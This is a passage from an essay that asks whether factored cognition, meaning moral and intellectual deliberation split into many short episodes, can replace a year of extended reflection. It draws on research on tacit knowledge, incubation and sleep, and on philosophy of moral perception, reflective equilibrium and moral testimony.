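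Reading also does not always provide understanding at a steady rate. A newcomer to the sapphire experiment could have read about patience in a few seconds, but the Glasgow team seems to have needed to watch someone being patient.

### Small steps need the right concepts

Research on memory gives some reason to think this kind of understanding can be split up, because even a person who thinks about a problem for a year can consider only a small part of it at any moment. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and Nelson Cowan later put the number closer to four. If each of the woman's best ideas came from combining four or five things, perhaps somebody else could have combined the same things in ten minutes.

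In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) model this limit formally. A thinker knows a set of facts but can combine at most *L* of them in one step. If a conclusion follows from the facts she combines, she can add it to what she knows and use it later. She can only reach conclusions that she has a concept for, so what she can work out depends on her concepts as well as on *L*.

In their example, Mr Green wants to know how much tax he will owe this year if he sells an asset now. The answer depends on ten facts about his income, his profit and the tax rules. He can work it out in one step if he can combine all ten facts at once, or in four steps if he can combine only five at a time. With his original concepts, he can't reach the answer if he can combine fewer than five. But if he also has three intermediate concepts, such as the amount of income subject to a minimum tax, he can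 reach it in seven steps by combining three facts at a time.

Akerlof and colleagues prove a general version of this. A thinker who can combine only two facts at a time can still reach every conclusion her facts support if she has a rich enough set of concepts, though it may take an enormous number of steps. Without the right concepts, she can never reach some conclusions, however long she continues. This is strong theoretical support for short episodes, because it means that small steps need not limit what a chain of reasoning can reach.

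The model is less helpful than it looks for two reasons. First, the thinker remembers everything she has worked out and can use any of it at any time, whereas someone in a tree knows only what her brief contains. Second, the model describes which conclusions can be reached and the fewest steps needed to reach them, assuming somebody takes those steps. It doesn't explain how the right combination of facts comes to mind.

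It also leaves open where new concepts come from, which matters a great deal for questions such as discounting. Economists distinguish between giving future benefits less weight because future people will probably be richer and giving them less weight merely because they come later. Somebody who misses this distinction can reason for months without making progress. Once someone has drawn it, they can explain it in a sentence, and anyone who reads that sentence can reason better in ten minutes than they could before. Much of what a person gains from long immersion may be similarly hard to find but easy to share.

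Expert memory is an example of knowledge that can't be passed on in writing. In an experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, chess players looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to reproduce it. Experts placed about 16 of the 20 pieces correctly, and novices about four. The usual explanation is that experts see familiar groups of pieces as single units, or chunks, so they have only a few items to remember. A novice has to see a great many positions to acquire these chunks and can't get them by reading a list, just as a medical student can't learn to read X-rays from a verbal description of shadows.

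So it matters whether the woman's feel for bad arguments is more like the economists' distinction or the chess player's eye. It is probably a mixture of the two. If she examined ten arguments she had rejected on instinct, she might find that six made the same mistake, which she could name and explain in a paragraph. She might find nothing in common among the other four, and her successors would have to do without her judgement or learn to judge such arguments for themselves. Moral perception, the ability to notice what matters in a situation, may be similarly hard to pass on.

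### Who could write the textbook?

The natural answer to all these difficulties is to write better summaries. Textbooks already condense huge amounts of work. Mathematicians took generations to develop calculus, and students now learn the basics in a few months. Defenders of short episodes can hope that a good enough textbook would let someone learn the necessary background in any subject within a day, or even ten minutes.

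Tsoukas, who writes about knowledge in organisations, criticises the popular idea that tacit knowledge can be converted into explicit knowledge. He holds that it can't be put into words even in principle, although people can still talk usefully about the skilled work they do. Polanyi gives the example of a driving manual. A person can learn the manual by heart without ever having seen a car, but he learns to drive only by sitting at the wheel and working out what each instruction means in practice. He still needs that practice, though the manual makes it more efficient.

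A textbook also needs an author, and someone who has spent a day on general relativity can't write the book that lets others learn it in a day. The example of Collins's middlemen suggests that the author must have been immersed in the subject for years. But immersion isn't sufficient, because of mismatched salience. After years of work, an expert no longer notices what she takes for granted, so her brief will leave it out.

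People who think in short episodes can help with that. A newcomer who gets stuck on the third paragraph of a draft has found a problem that the expert couldn't see. In his sapphire paper, Collins compares this to anthropology, where a community's habits become noticeable when an outsider looks at them. *Replication after Collins*, a study of psychologists who repeat each other's experiments, also finds that trying to repeat someone's work makes researchers think about the tacit skills involved. Each reader is fresh only once, but a process with thousands of short episodes can keep bringing in new ones.

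Yudkowsky's one-day agents might make progress in this way without any expert. Suppose an agent spends seven hours of her eight-hour day learning algebra and the last hour trying to improve the lesson. Other agents test several versions on new learners and keep the one with the best exam results. If each round shortened the lesson by 10 per cent, it would take about 50 minutes after 20 rounds, and a learner would have seven hours left to start on calculus. Exam results would guide the improvements, as measured speeds did in the wheel experiment.

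This is the most promising reply to the objection from immersion, but there are good reasons to doubt it would go far enough. Lessons don't keep getting shorter at a steady rate, and school algebra still takes much longer than 50 minutes to learn after centuries of improvement by people who could devote whole careers to it. Somebody also has to write the exam. This is easy for algebra because the examiners already know the answers, but nobody could have written a calculus exam before anyone understood calculus.

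A more practical arrangement is to let a few people immerse themselves in the question and write briefs for everyone else. That would still suit a developer who wants short examples to train a machine on, because the readers would work in short episodes. It would do much less for someone who wants to protect moral thought from value corruption. The writers would spend months exposed to the influences that short episodes are meant to keep out, and thousands of readers would then rely on their judgement of what to include.

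## Does insight need time away from a problem?

Even a perfect brief contains only what its writer already understands, but people seem to have some ideas only after working hard on a problem and then leaving it alone. A ten-minute episode leaves no time for this, and if the solution occurs to the worker afterwards, nobody will ask her for it.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the classic account of such an idea in 1908. As a young man he had spent a fortnight trying to prove that a certain kind of function couldn't exist. One night he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and by morning had found a whole class of them. These functions keep the same value when one replaces the variable *z* with

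(az + b) / (cz + d)

for certain choices of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. He then went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto a bus, he suddenly saw that the same formulas describe how shapes move in non-Euclidean geometry, where the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees. He checked the idea when he got home, and it was right.

Poincaré considered whether the rest had refreshed him, but he thought it more likely that his mind had kept working without his noticing. Psychologists still disagree about this, and the answer matters a great deal for deliberation split into many short episodes.

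### Do breaks help?

In a typical incubation experiment, everyone spends the same total time on a problem, but some people have a break in the middle. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that breaks improved performance modestly, by about 0.3 standard deviations. A person with an average score after a break would therefore beat about 62 per cent of the people who didn't have one. In a newer analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect at 0.39, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.53.

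In the 2009 analysis, breaks helped most on divergent thinking tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, where they improved performance by about 0.65 standard deviations. They helped less with word and visual puzzles that have a particular solution. This is fairly good news for short episodes, because a second person can easily add to a list of uses for a brick.

Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and less when they spent the break on something demanding. On word puzzles, an easy task during the break worked better than rest. But Liu and colleagues found that the benefit hardly depended on how demanding the break was, so a theory shouldn't rely on the difference between easy and demanding breaks.

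### Sleeping on a problem

The best-known experiment on sleep and insight is one that Ullrich Wagner and his colleagues published in 2004. Participants received strings of eight digits, each of them a 1, a 4 or a 9. They combined the first two digits, combined the result with the third digit, and so on until they had seven results, the last of which was the answer. Two identical digits gave the same digit again, and two different digits gave the third one. For the string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4, the results are

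1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1, 9.

The last three results were always the three before them in reverse order, so the answer matched the second result. Nobody told the participants this, but those who noticed could stop after two steps, which cut their time per string from about 8.7 seconds to 2.4.

After 90 practice strings, 22 people slept for eight hours, 22 stayed awake through the night and 22 stayed awake through the day. When they went back to the task, 13 of the sleepers (59 per cent) discovered the rule, compared with five people (23 per cent) in each of the other groups. Only five of 20 people discovered the rule if they had slept but not practised first, so being well rested doesn't explain the difference. The sleepers who discovered the rule did so, on average, more than 100 strings after they resumed, so they didn't wake up with the answer.

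Later results are mixed. *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* (2023) reports a small replication in which four people (18 per cent) found the rule after undisturbed sleep and none did after staying awake, a difference that could be due to chance. Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues gave 77 people both kinds of puzzle named in the title of *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* (2018), and found that sleep made no difference.

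Studies of naps have produced conflicting results about which kind of sleep helps. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (Lacaux and colleagues, 2021), 83 per cent of people who only dozed lightly found the rule in Wagner's task, against 30 per cent of those who stayed awake and 14 per cent of those who fell into deeper sleep. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) preregistered a prediction of a similar pattern, but found that insight was most common after deeper sleep. Their participants judged the direction of moving dots, and could do much better if they noticed that colour had begun to indicate the answer. After 20 minutes set aside for a nap, 24 of the 28 people who reached deeper sleep noticed, compared with 14 of 22 light sleepers and 10 of 18 who stayed awake. The tasks differed, which may explain the conflict. People also weren't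 assigned to a stage of sleep, so those who fell asleep easily may have differed in other ways.

The evidence for dreams is weaker still. Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, recruited 20 people, nearly all of whom often realise they are dreaming while asleep. Each puzzle had its own soundtrack, and the team played the soundtracks for half of the unsolved puzzles while the participants slept. The sounds made people dream about the matching puzzles, but improved puzzle-solving only among participants whose dreams changed in this way. The team thought of that comparison after the experiment.

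Sleep probably helps people notice some regularities they have met many times during practice. There is much less reason to think it helps with problems in general.

### Does the mind keep working, or does it let go of a mistake?

One explanation of incubation is that some mental work continues during the break. For instance, thinking about a problem might activate related memories, and that activity could spread to a useful one. On this view, people who work in short episodes lose the benefit because their participation ends just as this work begins.

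The other explanation is that a break lets a mistaken approach fade. Someone who has tried 20 versions of the same bad idea finds it hard to think of anything else, but an hour later it is easier. If this is how breaks work, someone new to the problem should do at least as well as someone who returns from a walk, because the new person isn't stuck on the bad idea to begin with.

Most of the evidence fits both explanations: the mind may keep working on a problem during a break, or the break may help people forget a mistake. Longer preparation could give the mind more material to work on, or it could entrench a mistake that the break then helps people forget. Wagner's results favour continued work, at least for hidden rules, because sleep helped only those who had practised. Konkoly and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which sounds played during non-REM sleep made people more likely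 to solve the problems linked to those sounds. It is hard to see how forgetting a mistake would produce that effect.

In 2016, Smeekens and Kane tested several kinds of break and found no relationship between how much people's minds wandered during the break and how well they did afterwards. This also counts against the idea that people keep working on a problem in the background. If they did, more mind-wandering should have led to better results.

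Claims about "unconscious thought" have held up less well. In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reported that people choosing between several cars, each with a dozen features, chose better after a few minutes of distraction than after a few minutes of thinking about the choice. They concluded that the unconscious mind is better at weighing many considerations. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and his colleagues tested this on 399 people under conditions that should have favoured the effect, and found no advantage for distraction. They also found that the earlier positive results came mainly from small studies. If the effect had been confirmed, it would have been the most relevant form of incubation here, because deciding how much weight future people should get also involves weighing many considerations.

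Even if breaks work only by clearing away mistakes, a newcomer isn't always free of them. Nearly everyone who is asked to make four equal triangles from six matches starts by arranging the matches flat on a table, but the solution is to build a pyramid. A newcomer will start that way too, because she also assumes the triangles must lie flat. She is free only of mistakes that her predecessor picked up during the work, and she may inherit even those from the notes. In the wheel experiment, for example, people who received a theory about one factor mostly experimented with that factor.

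The organisers could give some newcomers the full notes and others only the problem. Those without notes would avoid inherited mistakes but miss whatever their predecessors had got right. For example, a mathematician who hadn't seen Poincaré's formula could not have recognised it as one already used in geometry.

### Can many people share a long wait?

Rafael Harth closely observed his own thinking while writing a series of essays on factored cognition. He says that thinking about a hard problem feels like waiting for the right hypothesis to appear. Choosing which sub-question to think about gives people a sense of control, but he believes they still depend on the brain to supply an explanation. Introspection like this is weak evidence about how the brain works, but if he is right, people who divide up a problem still have to wait for hypotheses about its parts.

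Whether many people thinking briefly can match one person thinking for a long time depends on how the chance of an idea changes over time. Suppose one person has a 50 per cent chance of a breakthrough in 100 hours. If every ten minutes offers the same chance, 600 people who think for ten minutes each also have a 50 per cent chance between them. But if a person's chance at any moment is proportional to the time they have already spent, the 600 have a chance of only about 0.1 per cent, and it would take 360,000 people to match the one. Notes could narrow the gap if they gave each newcomer some of the benefit of the earlier hours.

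Wagner's experiment shows how well fresh attempts can do in a favourable case. Five people had to be replaced because they discovered the rule during the 90 practice strings, which take about 13 minutes at 8.7 seconds each. That is five out of 71, or about 7 per cent. If each new person has a chance *p* of finding the rule, the chance that at least one of *n* people finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person has a 5/71 chance of finding the rule, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one of 13 people will find it. That is slightly better than the chance for one person who practises, sleeps for eight hours and tries again. The 13 people would need less than three hours of work in total. Anyone could then check a proposed rule by testing it on a few more strings, so nobody would have to judge who is right.

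This calculation depends on recruiting different people. Verleger, Rose and colleagues (2013), in *Insights into sleep's role for insight*, describe a "hard core" of about 20 per cent who discover the rule without sleep. A crowd of strangers will probably include a few of them. Christiano's tree consists of copies of one person, Hugh, and if the 20 per cent have some lasting ability that he lacks, a thousand copies of him might all miss the rule in the same way. Giving the copies different notes or starting points would help only if Hugh could find the rule from at least one of them.

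Short-lived workers also miss chances to contribute later. A commenter on one of Harth's essays compares a person's understanding to a team meeting in which someone sits quietly until a colleague proposes an idea she tried last week, and then says that it doesn't work. The commenter objects that in factored cognition she would present her report and leave before the idea came up. The woman with a year to spend can still return to her earlier work. In October she might read a paper on insurance and realise that it solves a problem she gave up on in May.

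A shared list of unsolved problems would partly help, since the person who reads the insurance paper could check it. This works if a one-line description of the problem makes the link obvious. Going by Harth's own account of what makes a good sub-problem, it often won't. An hour of general thought about a chess position produces many impressions that are hard to summarise, while the answer to "how good is this move?" may be a single word. Half-formed ideas are more like the impressions, so a worker who runs out of time may have nothing useful to write down, even if she was getting close to a solution.

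### From puzzles to problems that take years

Most of the benefits that psychologists have measured came from breaks that would fit into a longer episode. Löwe's participants worked for about 25 minutes, rested for 20 and worked for another 30, which would fit into a one-day episode but not a ten-minute one. A night's sleep wouldn't fit into a one-day episode, but the organisers could allow it by calling each person back the next morning. This would break the rule that everyone starts without any memory of the work, but it would add little to the time in which someone could corrupt that person's values.

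Some insights take months or years, too long for a short episode of deliberation, but the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal. Otto Loewi, who won a Nobel Prize for work on how nerves send signals, said he woke up with the idea for his crucial experiment. People remember stories like this because the ideas were right, and they rarely record the breaks that led to nothing. Poincaré warned that people sometimes feel certain about a sudden idea that turns out to be wrong.

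An effect of 0.3 standard deviations on short laboratory puzzles is very little evidence about whether a month away from a long research problem would help, or whether a thousand newcomers to the problem could replace that break. Konkoly's participants spent three minutes on each puzzle, and the experimenters already knew the solutions. In long research, the difficulty is often that nobody has asked the right question yet, and it may take months of learning new concepts before anyone can.

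Poincaré's discovery suggests that the answer may differ between parts of the same piece of work. Once he had written down his formula, he could have shown it to a hundred mathematicians who knew non-Euclidean geometry, and one of them might have recognised it within ten minutes, without needing time away from the problem. But he first had to find the functions, which took him a fortnight of failed attempts to prove that they didn't exist, and it is much less clear how he could have divided that work among other people.

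## What does moral reflection lose when nobody carries it through?

A year of moral thought can produce results that are harder to hand over than Poincaré's formula. The woman with a year to reflect may come to see some people differently, or to care about things she didn't care about in January. She may also get a large set of judgements to fit together, and understand why her conclusion is right as well as believe it. Philosophers have studied each of these changes, though not with decomposed deliberation in mind, and their accounts help show how much of her year's thinking other people could do for her.

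### The mother-in-law who looked again

The best-known example of a slow change in moral perception comes from Iris Murdoch's essay *The Idea of Perfection* (The Yale Review, 1964). A mother, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but pert, unpolished and childish. M behaves beautifully towards D and never lets her opinion show, but she suspects herself of being snobbish and jealous, so she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified. D may have emigrated or died in the meantime, in which case only M's mind has changed.

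Murdoch argued against philosophers such as Stuart Hampshire, who held that real thought has to lead to a conclusion or an action, and that anything real must be open to several observers. She believed M had achieved something morally important even though nobody could have observed it. In her view M "could not do this thing in conversation with another person", partly because the struggle depends on M's own personality. She also thought such changes are slow, although they consist of continual small efforts of attention.

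Any one of those efforts would fit into ten minutes, which is encouraging for short episodes. But their effects have to build up in one person. Suppose fifty strangers each spend ten minutes with D instead. If she seems brusque at first, most of them will write "brusque", and their matching reports will look like strong evidence when they are only first impressions. On the other hand, none of the strangers is jealous of D, and some might immediately notice the charm that M took so long to see.

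M can describe her new view to others, which is the obvious reply to Murdoch, but a written description would leave out a good deal. If she wrote, "D isn't vulgar, she's refreshingly simple, and I was being a snob," readers would have her conclusion within seconds.

One omission from M's note is the change in how D strikes her. In *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, Katsafanas (2024) compares this change to watching *The Goonies*, a film he loved as a child, thirty years later. The film's stereotypes now bother him as he watches, so his experience of the film has changed and not only his opinion of it. Someone who has read M's note may sincerely believe that D is refreshing and still wince whenever she interrupts, so he has to correct his reaction each time, whereas M no longer has that reaction.

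The note is also little help in judging what D does next. If D sends a short, blunt letter, M can probably tell whether it is frank or rude, but a reader of the note has only an adjective to go on. Adding twenty incidents with comments would help, much as worked examples help a student. But Murdoch thought that people can fully understand such words only if they know both the speaker and the person described. If M calls D "common", a listener needs to know M as well as D to understand what she means. Someone who says "You'd have to know her" may be giving a good reason that only a few others can appreciate.

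Murdoch did think that outsiders can help. An art critic can help a visitor see more in a painting if both are looking at it and the visitor knows something about the critic's ideas. Similarly, M could get help from someone who knew D and whose thinking M could follow. Short episodes might therefore do better if participants could meet the person in question, or at least read her letters, instead of relying on a colleague's summary. That would take each participant more than ten minutes, and it conflicts with the plan to show people only a small part of the problem.

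M's later view may not be the better one. Murdoch says she is imagining a case in which M deserves approval, and admits that in real life some people might think M was deluding herself. As Katsafanas points out, M's later view is more loving, but nothing in the story shows that it is more accurate. He also describes a man who starts reading misogynistic websites out of boredom and comes to see a harmless colleague as oppressive. His perception has changed just as M's has, so such a change doesn't guarantee improvement. Fifty strangers who had never read those websites could tell him something useful about his colleague, even if they couldn't have done M's looking for her.

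The loss is greatest for questions about particular people, such as whether to forgive a friend. It is smaller for questions about future generations, because even someone who reflects for a year cannot get to know people who will be born in a thousand years.

### Three judgements that agree in pairs

John Rawls, who introduced the term reflective equilibrium, wanted people to start from considered judgements, the ones they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then adjust these judgements and their principles to fit each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the "wide" version that Rawls favoured requires considering every plausible principle, every argument for and against it, and any relevant theory from psychology, economics or other fields. The entry calls this "impossibly demanding" in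 its pure form, because each argument can suggest new versions of a principle, which then have to be argued for and against. Rawls himself compared his theory with only a few familiar rivals.

It seems sensible to share this work, since one person can't finish it, but checking judgements for conflicts pair by pair would miss any that appear only when three or more are considered together. The organisers could list everyone's judgements and have people check each pair. Forty judgements make 780 pairs, which would take 130 hours at ten minutes each.

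Suppose a government can build a safe store for its nuclear waste or a cheap one that will leak in a thousand years. Someone might hold these three judgements:

- **A.** An act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off than she would otherwise have been.
- **B.** Building the cheap store makes no particular person worse off than she would otherwise have been.
- **C.** Building the cheap store is wrong.

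There is a good argument for B, although it sounds odd. The choice of store affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and over a thousand years this changes who is born. A woman injured by the leak would never have existed if the government had built the safe store. As long as her life is worth living, the cheap store hasn't made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

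Three people who each check one pair will find no conflict:

| Pair | What follows if both are true |
|---|---|
| A and B | Building the cheap store isn't wrong |
| A and C | The cheap store makes some particular person worse off |
| B and C | An act can be wrong without making any particular person worse off |

A sensible person could hold the position in any one row, but nobody can consistently hold all three, because if A and B are true, C must be false. The three checkers missed this inconsistency even though they did their jobs perfectly.

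They could check groups of three instead. Forty judgements make 9,880 such groups, which would take about 1,650 hours, still less than the woman's year. Groups of four would take about 15,200 hours. But a conflict can involve any number of judgements. If someone thinks that each of eleven causes deserves at least a tenth of a budget, any ten of those judgements are consistent, but all eleven together aren't. Someone who adds up the shares will notice this at once, but moral judgements rarely come with numbers to add up, and forty judgements form more than a trillion possible groups.

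Reflective equilibrium requires more than consistency. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry treats consistency as a weak requirement, because some of a person's beliefs must also support or explain others. Two judgements can be consistent just because they are unrelated.

Once a conflict has been found, someone has to decide what to give up. Suppose the woman rejects A. She then needs another explanation of why a couple do nothing wrong by deciding not to have a child who would have been happy. A's simple explanation was that their decision makes nobody worse off. Whether she is willing to lose it depends on how convincing she finds A, how shocking she finds the leaking store, and what else she believes about having children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that an elegant principle makes no difference to the equilibrium unless it convinces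 the person deliberating. In a tree of short episodes, only the person at the root, who has read five summaries, is in a position to be convinced of the whole.

Putting each judgement to a vote can create a conflict that no voter has:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second voter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third voter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

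Every voter is consistent, but the majority accepts all three judgements. Theorists of collective decisions call this the discursive dilemma. The organisers could avoid it by having people vote on complete sets of judgements, but then each voter would need to understand a complete set. In HCH, everyone is a copy of Hugh and starts with the same moral views. That makes the problem less likely, though copies who read different briefs might come to disagree.

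Short episodes may make it easier to avoid counting the same reason twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with a strong conviction that nobody should be very badly off. Her conviction supports the principle that society must ensure everyone has enough. She then argues for the same principle on seemingly independent grounds, that people should be badly off only through their own choices and that nobody is responsible for their choices. But if she believes that nobody is responsible only because of her original conviction, the new argument adds no further support. One person can easily miss this in her own reasoning. If everyone working on a question must write down what their answer rests on, someone else can notice when two answers rest on the same conviction.

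### Can somebody else do the changing?

Extended reflection can also give people values they didn't have before. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the effort to acquire such a value aspiration. Someone may take a music class because she would like to love classical music, although she can't yet hear what is good about it. She acts on what Callard, in *Aspiration*, calls proleptic reasons, which are imperfect versions of reasons she expects to grasp later. At first she may listen to Bach because cultured people seem to enjoy him. If the class succeeds, she will listen for the music itself and find her first reason a little embarrassing.

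It isn't obvious how a person could give herself new values. If they follow from her old ones, she hasn't really changed, and if they don't, the change seems like something that happened to her. Callard (2018) responds in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that the aspirant takes guidance from the person she is trying to become, whose values she can so far grasp only in part. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard rejects the idea that a person makes one decision to be different and the rest follows; a music student, for example, has to keep listening.

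The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* says something similar about love, which can change people "little by little". Smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does having coffee with them. But if one person did the smiling, another drank the coffee and a third went to dinner, nobody would be in love even though all the steps had taken place.

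Proleptic reasons are hard to pass on for much the same reason. "Keep listening, you'll see why later" is good advice for a student with months ahead of her but useless to someone who will stop in ten minutes. Whoever takes over will have to start again from the same imperfect reason.

A natural reply is that the people in the tree don't have to change, because they can ask those who already have. Aspirants do this all the time. DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self* quotes Callard calling them "characteristically needy people" who depend on parents, teachers and coaches. Many short episodes could even do better here than one long life, because a thousand people could interview parents, monks, former monks and people who gave up medicine to paint, while the woman can make only a few such changes herself.

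The philosopher L. A. Paul is less optimistic about what such interviews can tell us. In *Transformative Experience* (2015), Paul argues that people who face a choice involving a dramatically new experience, such as having a first child, can know very little about what their future will be like for them. Paul's 2019 summary of the book opens with Dracula offering to make you a vampire. His charming minions are sure you should accept. But if becoming a vampire changes what a person values, their enthusiasm may show only that vampires like being vampires, much as a contented cult member's report may show only that members like being in the cult.

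Even honest and sensible witnesses may struggle to explain what they learned. The John Templeton Foundation's *Pregnant Pause* reports that the philosopher Fiona Woollard found most philosophical writing on abortion unsatisfactory once she was pregnant. She also found it hard to convey her new understanding to people who had never been pregnant. A stranger with less practice at explaining ideas and a 100-word limit will probably do worse.

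Better questions would help somewhat. Another article from the John Templeton Foundation says Paul and a colleague, Xie, planned to survey expectant parents before and after the birth to find out whether they felt they had learned something profound that they could have learned in no other way. This is better than asking only afterwards, but Dracula's minions would also say they had learned something profound. Comparing people who changed in opposite directions would be more informative. If people who left a monastery still praise the same things about it as those who stayed, their agreement can't come simply from having a monk's values.

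It is unclear how much of this applies to the question about future generations. A year of reading economists and philosophers is a much milder experience than having a child. But the woman may start in January accepting only in principle that distant people matter, and by December she may care what happens to them. The 12,000 short thinkers could consult people who have spent their careers on the subject, but they should allow for the likelihood that people who remained unmoved have gone to work on something else.

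### A right answer without the reasons

People who deliberate only briefly and consult someone take that person's word for something, and so does everyone who later relies on their answer. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) asks why taking someone's word seems odd for moral questions. If you are wondering whether to eat meat, you can reasonably trust a knowledgeable friend about whether animals suffer. It seems stranger to ask her whether eating meat is wrong and simply adopt her answer.

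Hills's explanation is that testimony can give people moral knowledge but usually can't give them moral understanding, which is a set of abilities that they have to develop through practice. Suppose it is wrong to give future deaths less weight merely because they come later, and the reason is that the date makes a death no less bad for the person who dies. Someone who understands why it is wrong can usually do six things:

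- follow another person's explanation of it
- explain it in her own words
- draw the conclusion when she hears the reason
- supply the reason when she hears the conclusion
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case from a similar reason
- supply the right reason for the conclusion in a similar case

The person at the root of the tree could probably manage the first four after reading a good summary, but he is more likely to fail in similar cases. If someone asks him whether it is also wrong to discount money that future people will receive, he may say yes by analogy. But as economists point out, future people will probably be richer, which is a reason to discount money but not deaths. The woman with a year to reflect has come across this difference dozens of times.

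Messages in a tree can contain reasons as well as verdicts. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes transmission, where a learner takes someone's word and gains second-hand knowledge, from propagation, where the teaching leaves the learner with first-hand knowledge. A short thinker who wants to propagate his conclusion could send up a case that lets the next person see the point for herself. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues, in reply to Hills, that testimony can be a source of moral understanding.

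This works well over one link. If someone lower down has found a vivid case, the person above can grasp its point in two minutes. But each of the five answers that reach the root depends on many others, and its author understood only the few that he read. Even if every message is excellent teaching, each person knows only his own small part first-hand and the rest second-hand.

Philosophers disagree about whether Hills describes moral understanding correctly. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* defines it as the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience matters. On this view, a reader could pass all six tests and still lack what Woollard learned from being pregnant.

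Hills values understanding because it helps people to judge new cases, and because morally worthy action means doing the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not in response to the reasons that make it right. Robert Howell, another philosopher, worries instead about the character of someone who learns from testimony that he should help the needy. That person may feel no inclination to help, and the belief may have no connection to anything else he thinks. Hills answers that a true belief is a reasonable place to start, and that the inclination and the connections can come later.

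There is still a good case for settling for the verdict. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women he knows call certain men sexist, he often can't see why. Jones thinks he should have taken their word for it, and Hills accepts that people with poor judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. A government that must choose a waste store this year may be in Peter's position. People who live near the store a thousand years from now will care whether it leaks rather than whether the minister understood the non-identity problem.

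The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives us knowledge at best, but denies that this makes it bad to depend on reliable moral testimony. Jones and Schroeter (2014) add that people who deliberate together sometimes have to defer to each other, and that those who trust only themselves can ruin the discussion. The woman with a year to spend also defers to others. She doesn't repeat every economist's work, and she may accept a friend's judgement that she has been unfair to an argument.

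When one person reflects at length and publishes her conclusion, everyone else receives it as testimony. Extended reflection therefore produces only one more person who understands the whole answer than decomposed deliberation does. That is a small difference in a world of billions, but she can judge whether a new objection is serious and respond to it. People deliberating in short episodes could treat the objection as a new question and run the process again, provided someone recognised that it needed an answer.

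A person who carries the reflection through herself is also easier to hold responsible. In the talk *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills considered whether people who trust moral testimony can pass blame and requests for justification on to the speaker. If somebody asks the person at the root of a tree to justify the verdict, he can refer them to five people, who can each refer them to five more, but none of these people will be able to justify all of it.

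The argument for settling for a verdict also assumes the verdict is reliable. Peter could check over time whether the women were usually right about cases he did recognise. There is no comparable record for a tree's answer to a new moral question, and Hills notes that there are no accredited moral experts who could vouch for the answer.

### Should the aunt move out?

Katsafanas quotes Murdoch's description of a mother who is deciding whether to throw out an aunt and has to consider each member of the family carefully. The case is a useful test because the question is small enough to follow through a whole tree.

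Suppose the aunt is 74 and moved in three years ago after her husband died. She quarrels with everyone, and the teenage daughter has begun to avoid coming home. The mother collects some documents and gives the question to 13 strangers, who have ten minutes each. The person at the root writes four questions, about money, promises, the daughter and the aunt. Each recipient splits their question in two, so eight people work at the bottom. The work takes 130 minutes in total.

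| Step | Answer | Does it survive the split? |
|---|---|---|
| What would a small flat nearby cost? | $900 a month | Yes |
| What is the aunt's income? | $1,900 a month | Yes |
| What did the family promise her? | The mother wrote, "Stay as long as you need" | The words do, but perhaps not what both women took them to mean |
| Does such a promise hold if the guest makes others miserable? | Yes, but the family may find her a home elsewhere | Mostly, since strangers can test it on other cases |
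| How is the daughter doing at school? | Her marks have fallen since the autumn | Yes |
| How does she feel about living with her aunt? | She hates it, judging by her messages | Partly |
| What is the aunt like? | Hostile, judging by a list of twelve quarrels | No |
| What else could explain such behaviour? | Pain, grief, deafness, failing sight or dementia | Yes, as a list of possibilities |
| Combine the answers in pairs (four people) | She can afford a flat, the promise allows the move, the daughter is suffering, and the aunt seems hostile but may be ill | Yes for money, less well for the others |
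| Decide (the person at the root) | Ask her to leave, and help her find a flat | Only if the description of the aunt is right |

Much of this work is good. The figures would be the same whoever looked them up. The stranger who considered the promise may have judged it more fairly than the mother would, because he didn't want to be rid of anyone.

The description of the aunt is the step that fails. The mother listed their quarrels while she was angry and left out the evenings when nothing happened. If she looked again over the next few weeks, as M did, she might notice that most of the trouble starts after dark. The aunt can no longer make out people's faces, and she is frightened. One of the strangers suggested failing sight, but only as one of five possibilities he couldn't check. If the list had given the time of each quarrel, he might have spotted the pattern before the mother did. She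 didn't write down the times because she didn't know they mattered.

Her discovery would affect every other branch. A woman who is losing her sight may be unable to live alone in any flat, however cheap. She also still needs a home with the family in a way that the stranger who read the promise had no reason to consider. And the daughter may feel differently about a frightened aunt than about a cruel one. The 13 strangers could redo all their work in another 130 minutes, but somebody first has to notice that the aunt is afraid.

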